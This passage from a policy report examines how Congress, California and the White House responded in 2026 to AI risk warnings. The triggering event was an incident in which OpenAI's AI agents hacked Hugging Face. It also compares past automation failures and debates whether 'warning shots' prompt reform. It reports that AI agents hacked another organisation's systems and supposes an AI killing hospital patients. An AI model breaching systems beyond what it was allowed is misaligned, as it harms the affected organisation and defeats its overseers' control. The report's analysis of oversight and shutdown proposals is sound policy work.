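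| Week of 7 September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns and warns that AI could kill everyone within a decade |
| 9 September | California's governor signs two laws on AI auditing, and OpenAI urges Congress to pass mandatory safety rules |
| 10 September | The press reports that Senator Josh Hawley plans to investigate OpenAI over the attack |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for slower development of AI's abilities |
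| 14 September | President Trump calls the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" |
| 29 September | Trump and the leaders of six technology companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 30 September | An official confirms that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI companies |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |

The attack fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it was sudden and rare, and it harmed an identifiable victim. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay are closer to substitute focusing events, since neither involved a new harm. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed with Amodei, and AI-related shares fell around the world on the next trading day.

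Some responses that seem to follow from these events had other origins. Axios reported that the FTC inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack, so the attack probably did not prompt it. One of the California laws, SB 813, passed the state Assembly by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, about a week before Coxon resigned, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

### Whether the attack or the warnings moved legislators

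The attack clearly influenced some bills. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited it when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the standards institute NIST write guidelines for controlling AI agents. Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and sent the company 16 questions. He and Senator Chris Murphy also proposed a law that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents.

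The warnings seem to have mattered more to the Senate's leaders. Majority leader John Thune, who decided which bills reached a vote, was negotiating an AI safety bill with fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. LaCasse reports that people familiar with the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) also describes alarm growing after the resignation.

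This evidence is suggestive at best. The sources were anonymous. Congress is usually away in August, so legislators had little chance to react to the attack before September, and the investigation reports had appeared less than two weeks before Coxon resigned. A second Reuters article, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, cites both the agents' hacking and researchers' warnings as sources of pressure.

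The proposals were older than the events of the summer. Thune and Klobuchar had introduced a version of their bill in 2023. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft plan that was already dividing House Democrats by June 2026. The summer's events gave legislators a reason to return to texts they already had, as Kingdon would have expected.

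The Senate bill's content also suggests that the warnings did more to create urgency than to determine which risks it covered. Coxon was worried about a race to build self-improving AI, and the July attack involved hacking, but Cruz said the bill would deal with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". He probably chose the dangers that senators of both parties could most easily agree on.

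AI companies were also trying to influence Congress directly. On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices asking them to pass safety legislation. This fits Khanal and colleagues' argument that technology companies now act in all three of Kingdon's streams. Trump found such requests suspicious, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. But Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, argued in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) that because industries do not normally ask to be regulated, these requests should end the debate over whether government needs to act. Neither argument settles much, because a company can sincerely fear its technology and still prefer rules that suit it better than its rivals.

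### Why the Senate bill stalled

The Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", under which developers of the most advanced models would have to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test products. The government might also be able to block an unsafe model's release, though the company could challenge the decision in court.

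Thune said Congress could set guardrails for the most serious threats without harming America's position in the AI race. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted "decisive congressional action immediately", according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Trump's ally Steve Bannon, on the right, both called for restrictions on the same day.

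Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argued that companies that wanted to slow down could do so without being told to. He said a moratorium would give up America's lead over China, with serious consequences for national security. Trump said the government already had the powers it needed. Senator John Kennedy proposed a "kill switch" for AI that companies would control. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, report that he thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election.

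By 29 September the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), Everett and Gold quote Cruz saying that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. Trump signed the accord with the technology companies later the same day, so the signing did not cause the talks to stall.

Several obstacles had built up by then, and it is hard to rank them:

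- The House was due to sit for only one week before the election, and the Senate for three.
- Many Democrats expected to win at least one chamber and could hope for a stronger law in January.
- The draft would have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws, which many Democrats and some Republicans opposed.
- Trump seemed unlikely to sign the result.

In Herweg and colleagues' terms, the agenda window opened in September but the decision window did not. Officials who had paid little attention to AI safety in June were negotiating its details three months later, but they never had a majority for any single text.

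### What the election changed

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. When the new Congress convenes in January 2027, they will control its hearings and be able to demand documents. Even if every Democrat votes together, though, most bills will need four Republican senators to reach the usual 60 votes, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

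In one exit poll, 56% of respondents said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined AI with data centres, someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills would have given the same answer as someone who feared extinction from AI, and neither answer would show that the voter cared about benefit offices.

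The results of other votes suggest that data centres mattered a great deal. Voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from data centres' costs. The AI safety bill did not get nearly as far. This difference fits Schiff's earlier finding that Congress responded more to public discussion of AI's economic side than to discussion of its ethics. Each data centre has a known location, neighbours and an effect on electricity bills, so its opponents can find one another easily.

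A scandal then took up much of the lame-duck session. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned in November after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, but the board reinstated him after Trump intervened. Legislators who already wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China moved to add them to the annual defence bill, which Trump needed to get more military spending. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes one advocate's estimate that at least a couple of the measures had as much as a 65% chance of passing.

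The chip proposals reached that point about five weeks after the scandal became public on 29 October. Legislators had already written the bills, House leaders of both parties supported the idea, and a must-pass bill was available to carry them. The AI safety bill had more alarming warnings behind it but none of these advantages.

### Which risks the proposals covered

The table compares the main texts by whether they deal with slow-moving risks.

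| Text | What it does or would do | Status in early December | Jobs or human decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies check their own frontier models and hire outside auditors | Signed, voluntary | Neither |
| SB 813 (California) | The state designates independent organisations to assess frontier models | Law | Neither directly |
| AB 1405 (California) | The state registers AI auditors | Law | Possibly, if auditors examine workplace or benefits systems |
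| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Developers must try to prevent catastrophe | Stalled | Neither |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Under revision in the House | Only AI companies' use of AI to build new models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut their systems down | Introduced | Neither |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST guidelines on tracking and controlling agents | Proposed | Indirectly, through records of what agents do |
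| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Introduced, with a new attempt planned for January | Sanders gives jobs as one reason for it |
| National Workforce Transition Fund | Money for retraining and for employers that keep staff | Proposed | Jobs |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | A search for ways to support workers affected by AI | Introduced | Jobs |

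In the accord, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models, assign an internal team to confirm that the monitoring works, hire an independent evaluator and have a board committee oversee everything. The companies promised to watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a phrase that closely matches what happened in July. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes these commitments in full.

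None of the accord's promises cover what happens to the people who use a model, so a company could keep every one while its customers lost the ability to work without its product. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also lets each company choose its evaluator and sets no common testing method.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The new term could narrow the policy image. An official who thinks of the subject as superintelligence might not see that it includes the housing benefit office, where software drafts routine letters.

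California's SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 gives the agency another year to set up a register of AI auditors, and unregistered firms may not sell the audits the law covers. Unlike the accord, these laws give the state a say in who counts as an independent auditor.

The laws could eventually help with AI delegation, depending on what an audit includes. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 defined a covered audit partly as a check on whether an AI system complies with state law. If the final rules keep that definition, a registered auditor could examine whether an employer's human reviewers meet California's privacy and employment rules, and planting errors for the reviewers to catch would be a natural way to do it. But the laws would only ensure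 that qualified auditors exist, so another rule would have to require employers to hire them.

SB 813's author, Jerry McNerney, also sponsored the original bill against firing by AI. California dealt with frontier models and with delegation to AI at work in the same month, through separate laws. Unions were already campaigning for the workplace bill before the July attack, so it did not need the attack to reach the agenda.

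**Shutdown rules.** The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to keep a way of suspending their systems, and the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Officials would be reluctant to order one if thousands of offices, like the housing office, could not pay claimants without AI. Requiring essential services to keep enough trained staff to manage without AI would make a shutdown easier to order. This is one of the few measures against a slow-moving risk that clearly belong in a bill about sudden ones.

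The Stop Rogue AI Act would lead organisations to track their AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. These measures are meant to improve security, but the records could also show how much work an organisation has handed over to agents.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to regulating delegation, though only within AI companies. According to Lau and colleagues, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Legislators were therefore willing to ask how much control people had given up over AI research, where the possible result was a catastrophe, but they have not asked this about hospitals or benefit offices.

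**Jobs.** Senator Mark Warner proposed the workforce fund in July as part of a wider AI framework, and worked with the Republican Mike Rounds on the commission bill. These proposals would help people after AI has changed their work, or study how to help them, but wouldn't limit what an employer may hand over to AI. In December Sanders described AI as a threat to jobs and health as well as to humanity's future, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. His remedy was still a ban on superintelligence and a new federal department to regulate advanced models.

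Campaign groups narrowed their requests too. On 16 September a coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and protection for stronger state laws. The signatories included Consumer Reports and the Economic Security Project's campaign arm, which might have been expected to bring up prices or wages. The coalition called the list a minimum and mentioned protections for whistleblowers and for children using chatbots as further steps. Neither list included jobs or human oversight of everyday decisions. A short list was probably easier for groups from the left and right to sign, but it gave senators no request about delegation to consider.

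The new arrangements for monitoring AI are also built around incidents. Senior Democrats on House committees have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. More than two dozen House members have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess what went wrong whenever an AI system malfunctions. A gradual change, such as ten years of retirements at the housing office, would not trigger a report to either group.

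### Proposals for a commission

Proposals for a new body to examine AI as a whole left the most room for slow-moving risks. In October, Baird called for a bipartisan commission of legislators, former officials, companies and independent experts that would report within six months. One of her four questions concerned the responsibilities of organisations that deploy AI, as well as those that develop it. That would cover the housing ministry, which most of the bills leave out.

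Baird's precedents are less encouraging than she suggests. One is a commission that, after the Cold War, urged American intelligence agencies to turn towards threats such as terrorism, years before most Americans saw the danger, but the attacks of September 2001 still happened. The other, the work that led agencies to share more intelligence, came after those attacks.

In November Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, a temporary body that would handle the subject in one place. He said Senate Democrats had formed an AI working group three years earlier, but Congress had made too little progress since. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports the reaction. Chris Van Hollen, who was running to lead the Senate Democrats, supported a joint committee because AI affects so many areas of life. Ron Wyden, who will chair the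 finance committee, wanted to see the details first, and Sanders did not endorse the idea. Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", though he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the new Congress.

Incoming House committee leaders were also trying to protect their own authority by lobbying against a special panel, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. Baumgartner and Jones would expect this, since a policy monopoly depends on controlling who decides. The chairs also have a practical argument, because a new committee would take months to hire staff and learn the subject. But AI delegation is split between committees, as it is between regulators, and that split is part of the problem.

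Van Hollen lost the leadership vote to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer's office had promised an ambitious AI agenda for January that would cover workers and consumers as well as national security, but he had not said whether he supported a special committee. In October, Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, did not rule one out.

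## Which AI failures could prompt structural reform

When AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, legislators responded with bills about hacking. Another kind of AI failure would have brought forward other victims, experts and proposals, so some failures are more likely than others to lead to structural reform. Studies of past disasters help explain which.

### How disasters changed the debate in Congress

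Birkland's 1998 study compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear power accidents in the United States. He used testimony at congressional hearings to see what witnesses discussed after an event and which groups they represented. Events could change which subjects dominated the discussion. They could also lead groups to organise, depending on the kind of event and who was already active in the field.

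After an accident, groups that want a new policy present it as proof of a wider failure. Groups content with the existing policy try to contain the issue, for example by calling the accident a freak occurrence. The *Exxon Valdez* spill helped environmental groups make their case because the oil had an owner to blame and television viewers could see the dead birds and otters. Hurricanes killed more people, but nobody had caused them and few national groups existed to demand prevention, so the debate was mostly about relief. A small community of scientists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for research and safer buildings.

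Nuclear accidents led to arguments about what had happened. In 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, but little radiation escaped. Opponents of nuclear power called it a near-disaster, while the industry replied that the containment building had worked.

If the housing benefit office's AI system failed, few national groups would be ready to draw wider attention to it. The caseworkers' union might try, and the software supplier would probably try to limit that attention by blaming one faulty update. Birkland measured discussion, though, and a committee can hold hearings on a new subject without changing the law.

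### What lasted after three crises

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, examines when a crisis leads to lasting international rules. It uses published research and expert interviews to compare the financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers' files and demanded payment.

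| | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | WannaCry, 2017 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Over $2 trillion in lost asset values | Over 200,000 infected computers in a day | Over 7 million recorded deaths |
| Who could respond | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Britain's new cyber security centre and private firms | The WHO, which could not enforce its advice |
| Agreement on the cause | Broad | Broad | Little, with disputes over the virus's origin |
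| What lasted | The Financial Stability Board (FSB) and stricter capital rules for banks | Central coordination of cyber incidents in Britain, but few international rules | A pandemic agreement with weak commitments |

The 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had fixed the flaw two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed the update. An independent researcher stopped the spread the day it began by buying a web domain. The danger had built up slowly as organisations put off routine updates, but the harm was sudden and easy to trace.

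Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce durable rules when it meets four conditions:

- The problem is clear and undeniable.
- The harm affects all the major powers about equally.
- It falls in a field where people already accept technical experts' authority.
- Institutions for coordinating a response already exist.

Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions matter most, and the researchers chose the cases knowing how they had turned out. The condition about equal harm concerns agreement between countries, so a housing ministry reforming its own offices wouldn't need to meet it, but the other three also apply to domestic reform. Wilkinson and colleagues also warn that lasting rules can be unfair. For example, poorer countries had little say in the rules that followed the financial crisis.

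The capital rules did more than correct the mistakes that caused the crisis. A bank with more capital can absorb losses from bad mortgages, a flood or faulty software. Trained staff could similarly protect an office that uses AI, because they can take over the work whatever goes wrong with the system.

### The pull of the nearest remedy

Officials often respond to a failure by fixing its immediate cause, which is quick and easy to explain but may do very little to make the next failure less likely. Suppose the housing office's system could break down in ten unrelated ways, each with a 1% chance in a given year. The chance of at least one breakdown is 9.6%. If one happens and the supplier permanently fixes its cause, the chance falls only to 8.6%, whereas trained staff would limit the damage from all ten.

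Three failures of automated systems, none of which involved modern AI, suggest how strong this tendency is.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more than 1,000 points and recovered within the hour, according to WatersTechnology's *The Consolidated Audit Trail faces an uncertain fate*. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, describes in the statement *Crash Cart* how a firm had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If frightened traders then passed contracts back and forth, raising volume to 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500 into a falling market.

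Within weeks, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share trading, approved automatic trading pauses for shares whose prices moved too far in five minutes. These pauses work whatever caused the price to move, so they were a better remedy than repairing one program. But firms could still let software do their trading.

Regulators had struggled to explain the crash because nobody had a complete record of trades across markets. On 26 May the SEC proposed a database to provide one, the consolidated audit trail. The final rule came in July 2012 and the exchanges' plan for carrying it out in September 2014, according to the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. The SEC approved the plan in 2016, and the database did not cover trading until 2020, according to *Government in the Dark*, an article by SIFMA, a lobby group for securities firms that opposes parts of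 the system.

By then the crash was ten years old, and people were arguing about the cost of the database. Its initial budget for 2025 was about $249 million. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that a court ruled against its funding plan that July but put the decision on hold. In March 2026 the SEC approved cuts that included deleting data more than three years old, according to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026). A national register of AI use proposed after a failure would probably also arrive long after public interest had gone, and would need people to defend it.

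On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff had installed new software on seven of eight servers, and the eighth began running an old function that sent out millions of unwanted orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a 2010 rule that already required brokers to have controls against such errors. In 2014 the SEC adopted stricter rules on testing and reliability, but they applied mainly to exchanges and did not cover firms merely for being brokers. In 2023 it proposed extending them to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

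The loss was sudden and nobody disputed who had caused it, but most of it fell on Knight and its investors, so few outsiders had a reason to demand reform.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

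CrowdStrike responded by testing updates more, releasing them gradually, and giving customers more control over when they received them. Microsoft began changing Windows so that security products could run outside the core of the system, which would limit the damage from any supplier's mistake. A House subcommittee questioned a CrowdStrike executive that September, but Congress passed no law, and organisations remained free to depend on a single supplier.

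The outage suggests that even a sudden, widely felt failure with an obvious culprit may not lead to structural reform. It may have done little to change the law because the company could identify a simple technical cause and most services recovered within days. The victims also had little in common to organise around. The outage did show the value of keeping manual skills. Some airports wrote boarding passes by hand and some hospitals returned to paper records, but an office that had lost the equivalent skills would have had to wait for its systems to recover.

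### Comparing six kinds of AI failure

The judgements in the table below are the report's own, based on the cases above and in earlier sections. No study has tested them. The last column covers only the remedy officials would probably try first.

| Failure | Sudden? | Attributable to AI? | Widely felt? | Who would mobilise | Obvious remedy | Does the remedy reach AI delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
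| A shared model fails across many banks or hospitals | Yes | Usually, once the supplier finds the fault | Yes | Supervisors, customers and patients | Gradual updates and a second supplier | Partly, if regulators also test whether staff can work without AI |
| An AI agent breaches another organisation's security | Yes | Often, if records survive | Rarely, unless it stops a service | Security officials and AI researchers | Stronger containment and monitoring | Very little |
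| An AI system makes mass wrongful decisions | No, although its exposure may be | Eventually | Mainly by the victims | Victims' lawyers, journalists and MPs | Compensation and withdrawal of the system | Partly, if reform adds competent human review |
| A death follows conversations with a chatbot | Yes | Disputed | Through public sympathy | Parents and child safety groups | Age limits and warnings | Very little |
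| A public service cannot run without its AI | Yes | Yes | Strongly, though perhaps in one area | Claimants, unions and opposition politicians | A restored system, then a backup | Yes, if the backup consists of trained staff |
| A large employer replaces many workers at once | Yes | Disputed, since employers may cite other reasons | Yes, especially in one town | Unions and local politicians | Notice, severance pay and retraining | Partly, because it helps workers without limiting delegation |

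A shared model that failed in banking would come closest to the conditions that Wilkinson and colleagues describe. Many countries would lose money at once, and central banks and the FSB could respond immediately. Health ministries would have to set up more of the response themselves. A second supplier is cheaper than extra staff, but if both suppliers used the same underlying model, the backup could fail too.

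Harm to children may lead to regulation after far fewer victims than other harms would require. Bracy (2026), in *AI risks are here*, reports on a conference panel about the shocks that could force governments to regulate AI. Gill Whitehead, a visiting fellow at Oxford, said society has very little tolerance for harm to children. Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute warned that the causes of such harm are hard to prove, especially when a child talks to a chatbot in private. Children's deaths linked to chatbots are likely to lead to safer chatbots for teenagers, which would be worthwhile but would not affect how offices use AI.

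Mass wrongful decisions are more clearly connected to delegation, but Horizon and Robodebt led to the usual result of money for past victims and slower progress on rules for future systems. Layoffs would probably attract more attention in Congress, given Schiff's findings about economic issues, but the response could be a retraining fund like the one Senator Warner proposed in July.

The AI failure most likely to lead to structural reform seems to be one that stops a public service because nobody can run it without AI. If a government office stopped paying people, for example, the public could ask why staff couldn't make the payments by hand without needing to understand the software. A minister could promise to repair the system, but that would not explain why the office had no other way to pay people.

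How long the failure lasts would matter a great deal. If the housing office decides 200 claims a week, an outage of two working days delays 80 of them, and an apology from the supplier might settle the matter. An outage of six weeks delays 1,200, which means missed rent, eviction notices and daily local news coverage. Ministers would have time to look for retired caseworkers and find that few were available.

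Like any crisis at the end of a slow process, this failure would come late, because it can happen only after the skills have gone. A stress test like the one in the mortgage example could reveal the same weakness earlier, but it would attract less attention than unpaid rent.

Failures can also combine. Simon MacDougall, who chaired the panel that Bracy reports on, said that the biggest event does not always lead to new regulation, because timing, public pressure and how shocks combine also matter. A scandal over wrongful benefit decisions might lead to little reform by itself, but it would make a later outage at the same office much harder to dismiss as bad luck.

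### The argument over warning shots

People who worry about advanced AI often hope for a warning shot, an event that does limited harm and persuades governments to prevent something much worse. Sceptics doubt that such events persuade many people. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, made this point about Sydney, the erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. He wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can disagree about whether an event is a warning or a minor bug.

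Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, illustrates the problem with an imaginary disaster in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025). In her example, an AI system controlling hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive care patients, and reports come in from one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and a relative suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on another explanation.

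Her example also suggests how delegation could make blame harder to establish. Hospital staff who had stopped checking the equipment would have less to tell an investigator than staff who still understood it and might notice it behaving strangely. At the housing office, nobody may be able to say which decisions were wrong.

Disputes over blame are harder to settle when people do not trust the same sources. Wilkinson and colleagues describe falling trust in the media, governments and scientific institutions, and blame similar divisions for much of the failure to cooperate over COVID-19. Private companies also hold most of the information about how their AI systems fail. A supplier and a claimants' group could publish conflicting accounts of the same outage, and most readers would have no way to check either.

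Repeated incidents can also make people less alarmed. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that supports halting the development of more powerful AI, gives the example of armed drones and robots, which militaries have introduced step by step, with each step becoming normal before the next. Its criteria for assessing possible warnings include whether an event is sudden, unexpected, clearly linked to AI and likely to turn people against further AI development. The post suggests that few events would have that last effect. After a pandemic that AI had helped to cause, governments might use more AI to find treatments, and after a cyberattack they might buy AI for defence.

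A shock can speed up a race, as it did when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957 and the United States responded by spending much more on science and education. After an AI failure at the housing office, a minister could similarly conclude that the country needed a better AI system.

These objections are strong, but they do not show that warnings are useless. *Preparing for a warning shot* replies that if the response to an event could go well or badly, people who prepare for it are more likely to influence the result. Elmore largely agrees, arguing that advocates must explain the risk beforehand so that people recognise it when something happens. One reader told her that campaigners should also keep proposals ready and protect their credibility until policymakers are listening. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how long an opportunity lasts and how much people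 can learn during it.

Birkland's evidence fits this reply better than the idea that a disaster's meaning is obvious without anyone explaining it. The *Exxon Valdez* spill helped environmental groups because they were already organised and could explain what the spill meant. The lead workers poisoned in the 1920s had no comparable allies to dispute the industry's account.

People who want to halt advanced AI need a failure that turns the public against it. Advocates for keeping trained caseworkers in claims offices have an easier task, because a minister who likes AI can still want an office that works when the AI fails. They need proof that the office had no other way to pay claims during the failure. The most useful person to interview during an outage may therefore be a caseworker who can say when she last decided a claim herself.

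## Scheduled windows and proposals prepared in advance

Kingdon distinguished between policy windows that open without warning, such as after a plane crash or a surprising election result, and those that follow a calendar. Scheduled windows exist because governments write budgets every year, hold elections and pass laws that expire unless legislators renew them (reauthorisation). A housing ministry, for example, knows years ahead when the contract for its AI system runs out, but it can't know when the system will fail. Scheduled windows suit slow-moving risks because they open whether or not anything has gone wrong.

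Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, tested how common scheduled windows are. He counted mentions of six subjects, including acid rain, drug abuse and capital punishment, in the Canadian parliament between 1977 and 1992. He looked for four types of window:

- **Routine** windows open on a schedule, as with a budget or an election.
- **Discretionary** windows open when a politician chooses to raise a subject.
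- **Spillover** windows open when attention to one subject draws in a related one.
- **Random** windows open after an accident or crisis.

Mentions of all six subjects rose around the speeches that open each session of parliament, though the correlations were weak (0.12 to 0.22). Spillover was stronger between Native affairs and the constitution, whose mentions had a correlation of 0.52. Howlett found no random windows, but his test could easily have missed them. He checked whether mentions followed regular cycles, as almost anything politicians discuss will if parliament sits to a timetable, and one accident in 16 years would hardly disturb the pattern. He also measured what politicians talked about, which may differ from what they adopted.

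The spillover result somewhat supports adding a rule on trained staff to a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems.

### How the Climate Change Act creates its own windows

Britain's *Climate Change Act 2008* set a long-term target for emissions and a timetable that makes Parliament return to the subject:

1. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body, advises on a cap on emissions for each five-year period, called a carbon budget.
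2. The government must set the cap by 30 June in the twelfth year before the period begins. If it departs from the Committee's advice, it must publish its reasons.
3. Both Houses of Parliament vote on the cap.
4. The government prepares policies to meet it and reports them to Parliament.
5. Each year the government publishes the country's emissions, the Committee reports on progress, and ministers must reply by 15 October.

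The seventh budget, for 2038 to 2042, was due in June 2026. War in the Middle East had raised energy prices, and the Conservatives and Reform UK were promising to drop net zero policies, according to Beament's *Government commits to 87% cut in UK’s climate emissions by 2040*. The government might well have waited if it had been free to choose the date. Instead, the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, accepted the Committee's advice of an 87% cut from 1990 levels, according to AP's *The UK government has set a target of an 87% cut in* (2026). The Commons approved it on 24 June by 329 votes to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026).

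Opponents could use the date too. The day before, the House of Lords had voted by 61 to 60 to regret the budget's likely effect on energy prices and industry, though the vote did not block it. A deadline doesn't guarantee attention. Smeeton notes in *Analysis*, written for a think tank that supports net zero, that the sixth budget never had a full Commons debate.

Ministers can't easily skip a step. In 2023 they needed a formal legal order to delay their reply to the Committee from 15 to 31 October. Campaigners have also gone to court. In July 2022 the High Court heard claims that the government had failed in its duties to prepare policies and report on them, and it ruled the plan unlawful, partly because the minister had approved it without knowing how much each policy would contribute (High Court, 2022). The government had to write a fuller plan. The court left the choice of policies to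 ministers and checked only whether they had followed the Act.

The EU AI Act also has review clauses, but they are weaker. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the European Commission to consider each year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must assess whether to add whole new areas to the high-risk list. It must also report on the entire Act by August 2029. No independent committee advises on these reviews, no measurement triggers a response, and legislators vote on new legislation only if the Commission proposes it.

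Postponing the high-risk duties makes the first large review less useful. The review will take place about eight months after those duties start to apply to stand-alone systems, and two years before they apply to some systems in public authorities. The Commission will have little evidence about offices like the housing benefit office unless somebody else collects it.

### What an equivalent for AI delegation would contain

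A similar law for AI delegation would need a published measure, a threshold and a duty to respond. The measure could come from the planted-error test, run by an independent audit office. The Climate Change Act compares emissions with a fixed year, 1990, which stops ministers from treating last year's level as normal. The first round of planted-error tests could provide the same kind of fixed baseline.

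The threshold is hard to set because scores vary by chance. Suppose each housing office must catch at least 60% of 200 planted errors each year. Staff who catch 65% of errors on average would score below 60% about 6% of the time, so about 18 of 300 such offices would fail each year by chance. If the law required a response only after two failures in a row, false alarms would fall to about one a year, but an office in real decline would wait another year for help.

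The duty to respond should fall on a specific person and have a deadline. For example, the housing minister might have to tell Parliament by 15 October how each failing office would recover its skills, or why it should not. The minister could still send an empty reply, but auditors, journalists and claimants' lawyers would know when to expect it.

Chatham House has a related proposal for emergencies, under which crisis powers would take effect automatically in conditions governments had defined beforehand, and courts would limit their use. For a slow-moving risk, the trigger could be a falling test score.

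A law like this would itself need a policy window, and about 400 MPs had backed the idea for the Climate Change Act before ministers proposed it. Without a new law, the ministry could start sooner by requiring planted-error tests in its next software contract.

### Softening up and the Kigali amendment

Kingdon used "softening up" to mean the slow work of getting officials, specialists and the public used to an idea before it has any chance of passing. It includes speeches, hearings, reports and failed bills. Because attention moves faster than this, Cairney advises producing the solution first and then looking for a problem (*Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Policy & Politics, 2018). He adds that softening up takes longest in US federal politics, while smaller governments can more often import a ready-made solution. A small country could therefore adopt California's definition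 of a competent human reviewer without repeating the years of argument behind it.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows that governments can draft a proposal years before the politics allow agreement. Manufacturers had replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but do trap heat. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed using the Protocol to reduce HFCs, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon proposed their own text. Chatham House reports that a full American-led draft was ready years before countries agreed the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. Governments also held informal discussions alongside the official talks, where they could explore ideas without committing themselves.

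Chatham House thinks a draft of this kind needs three things:

- **A settled core.** Governments agree early on the main obligations and wording, and on roughly how to enforce them.
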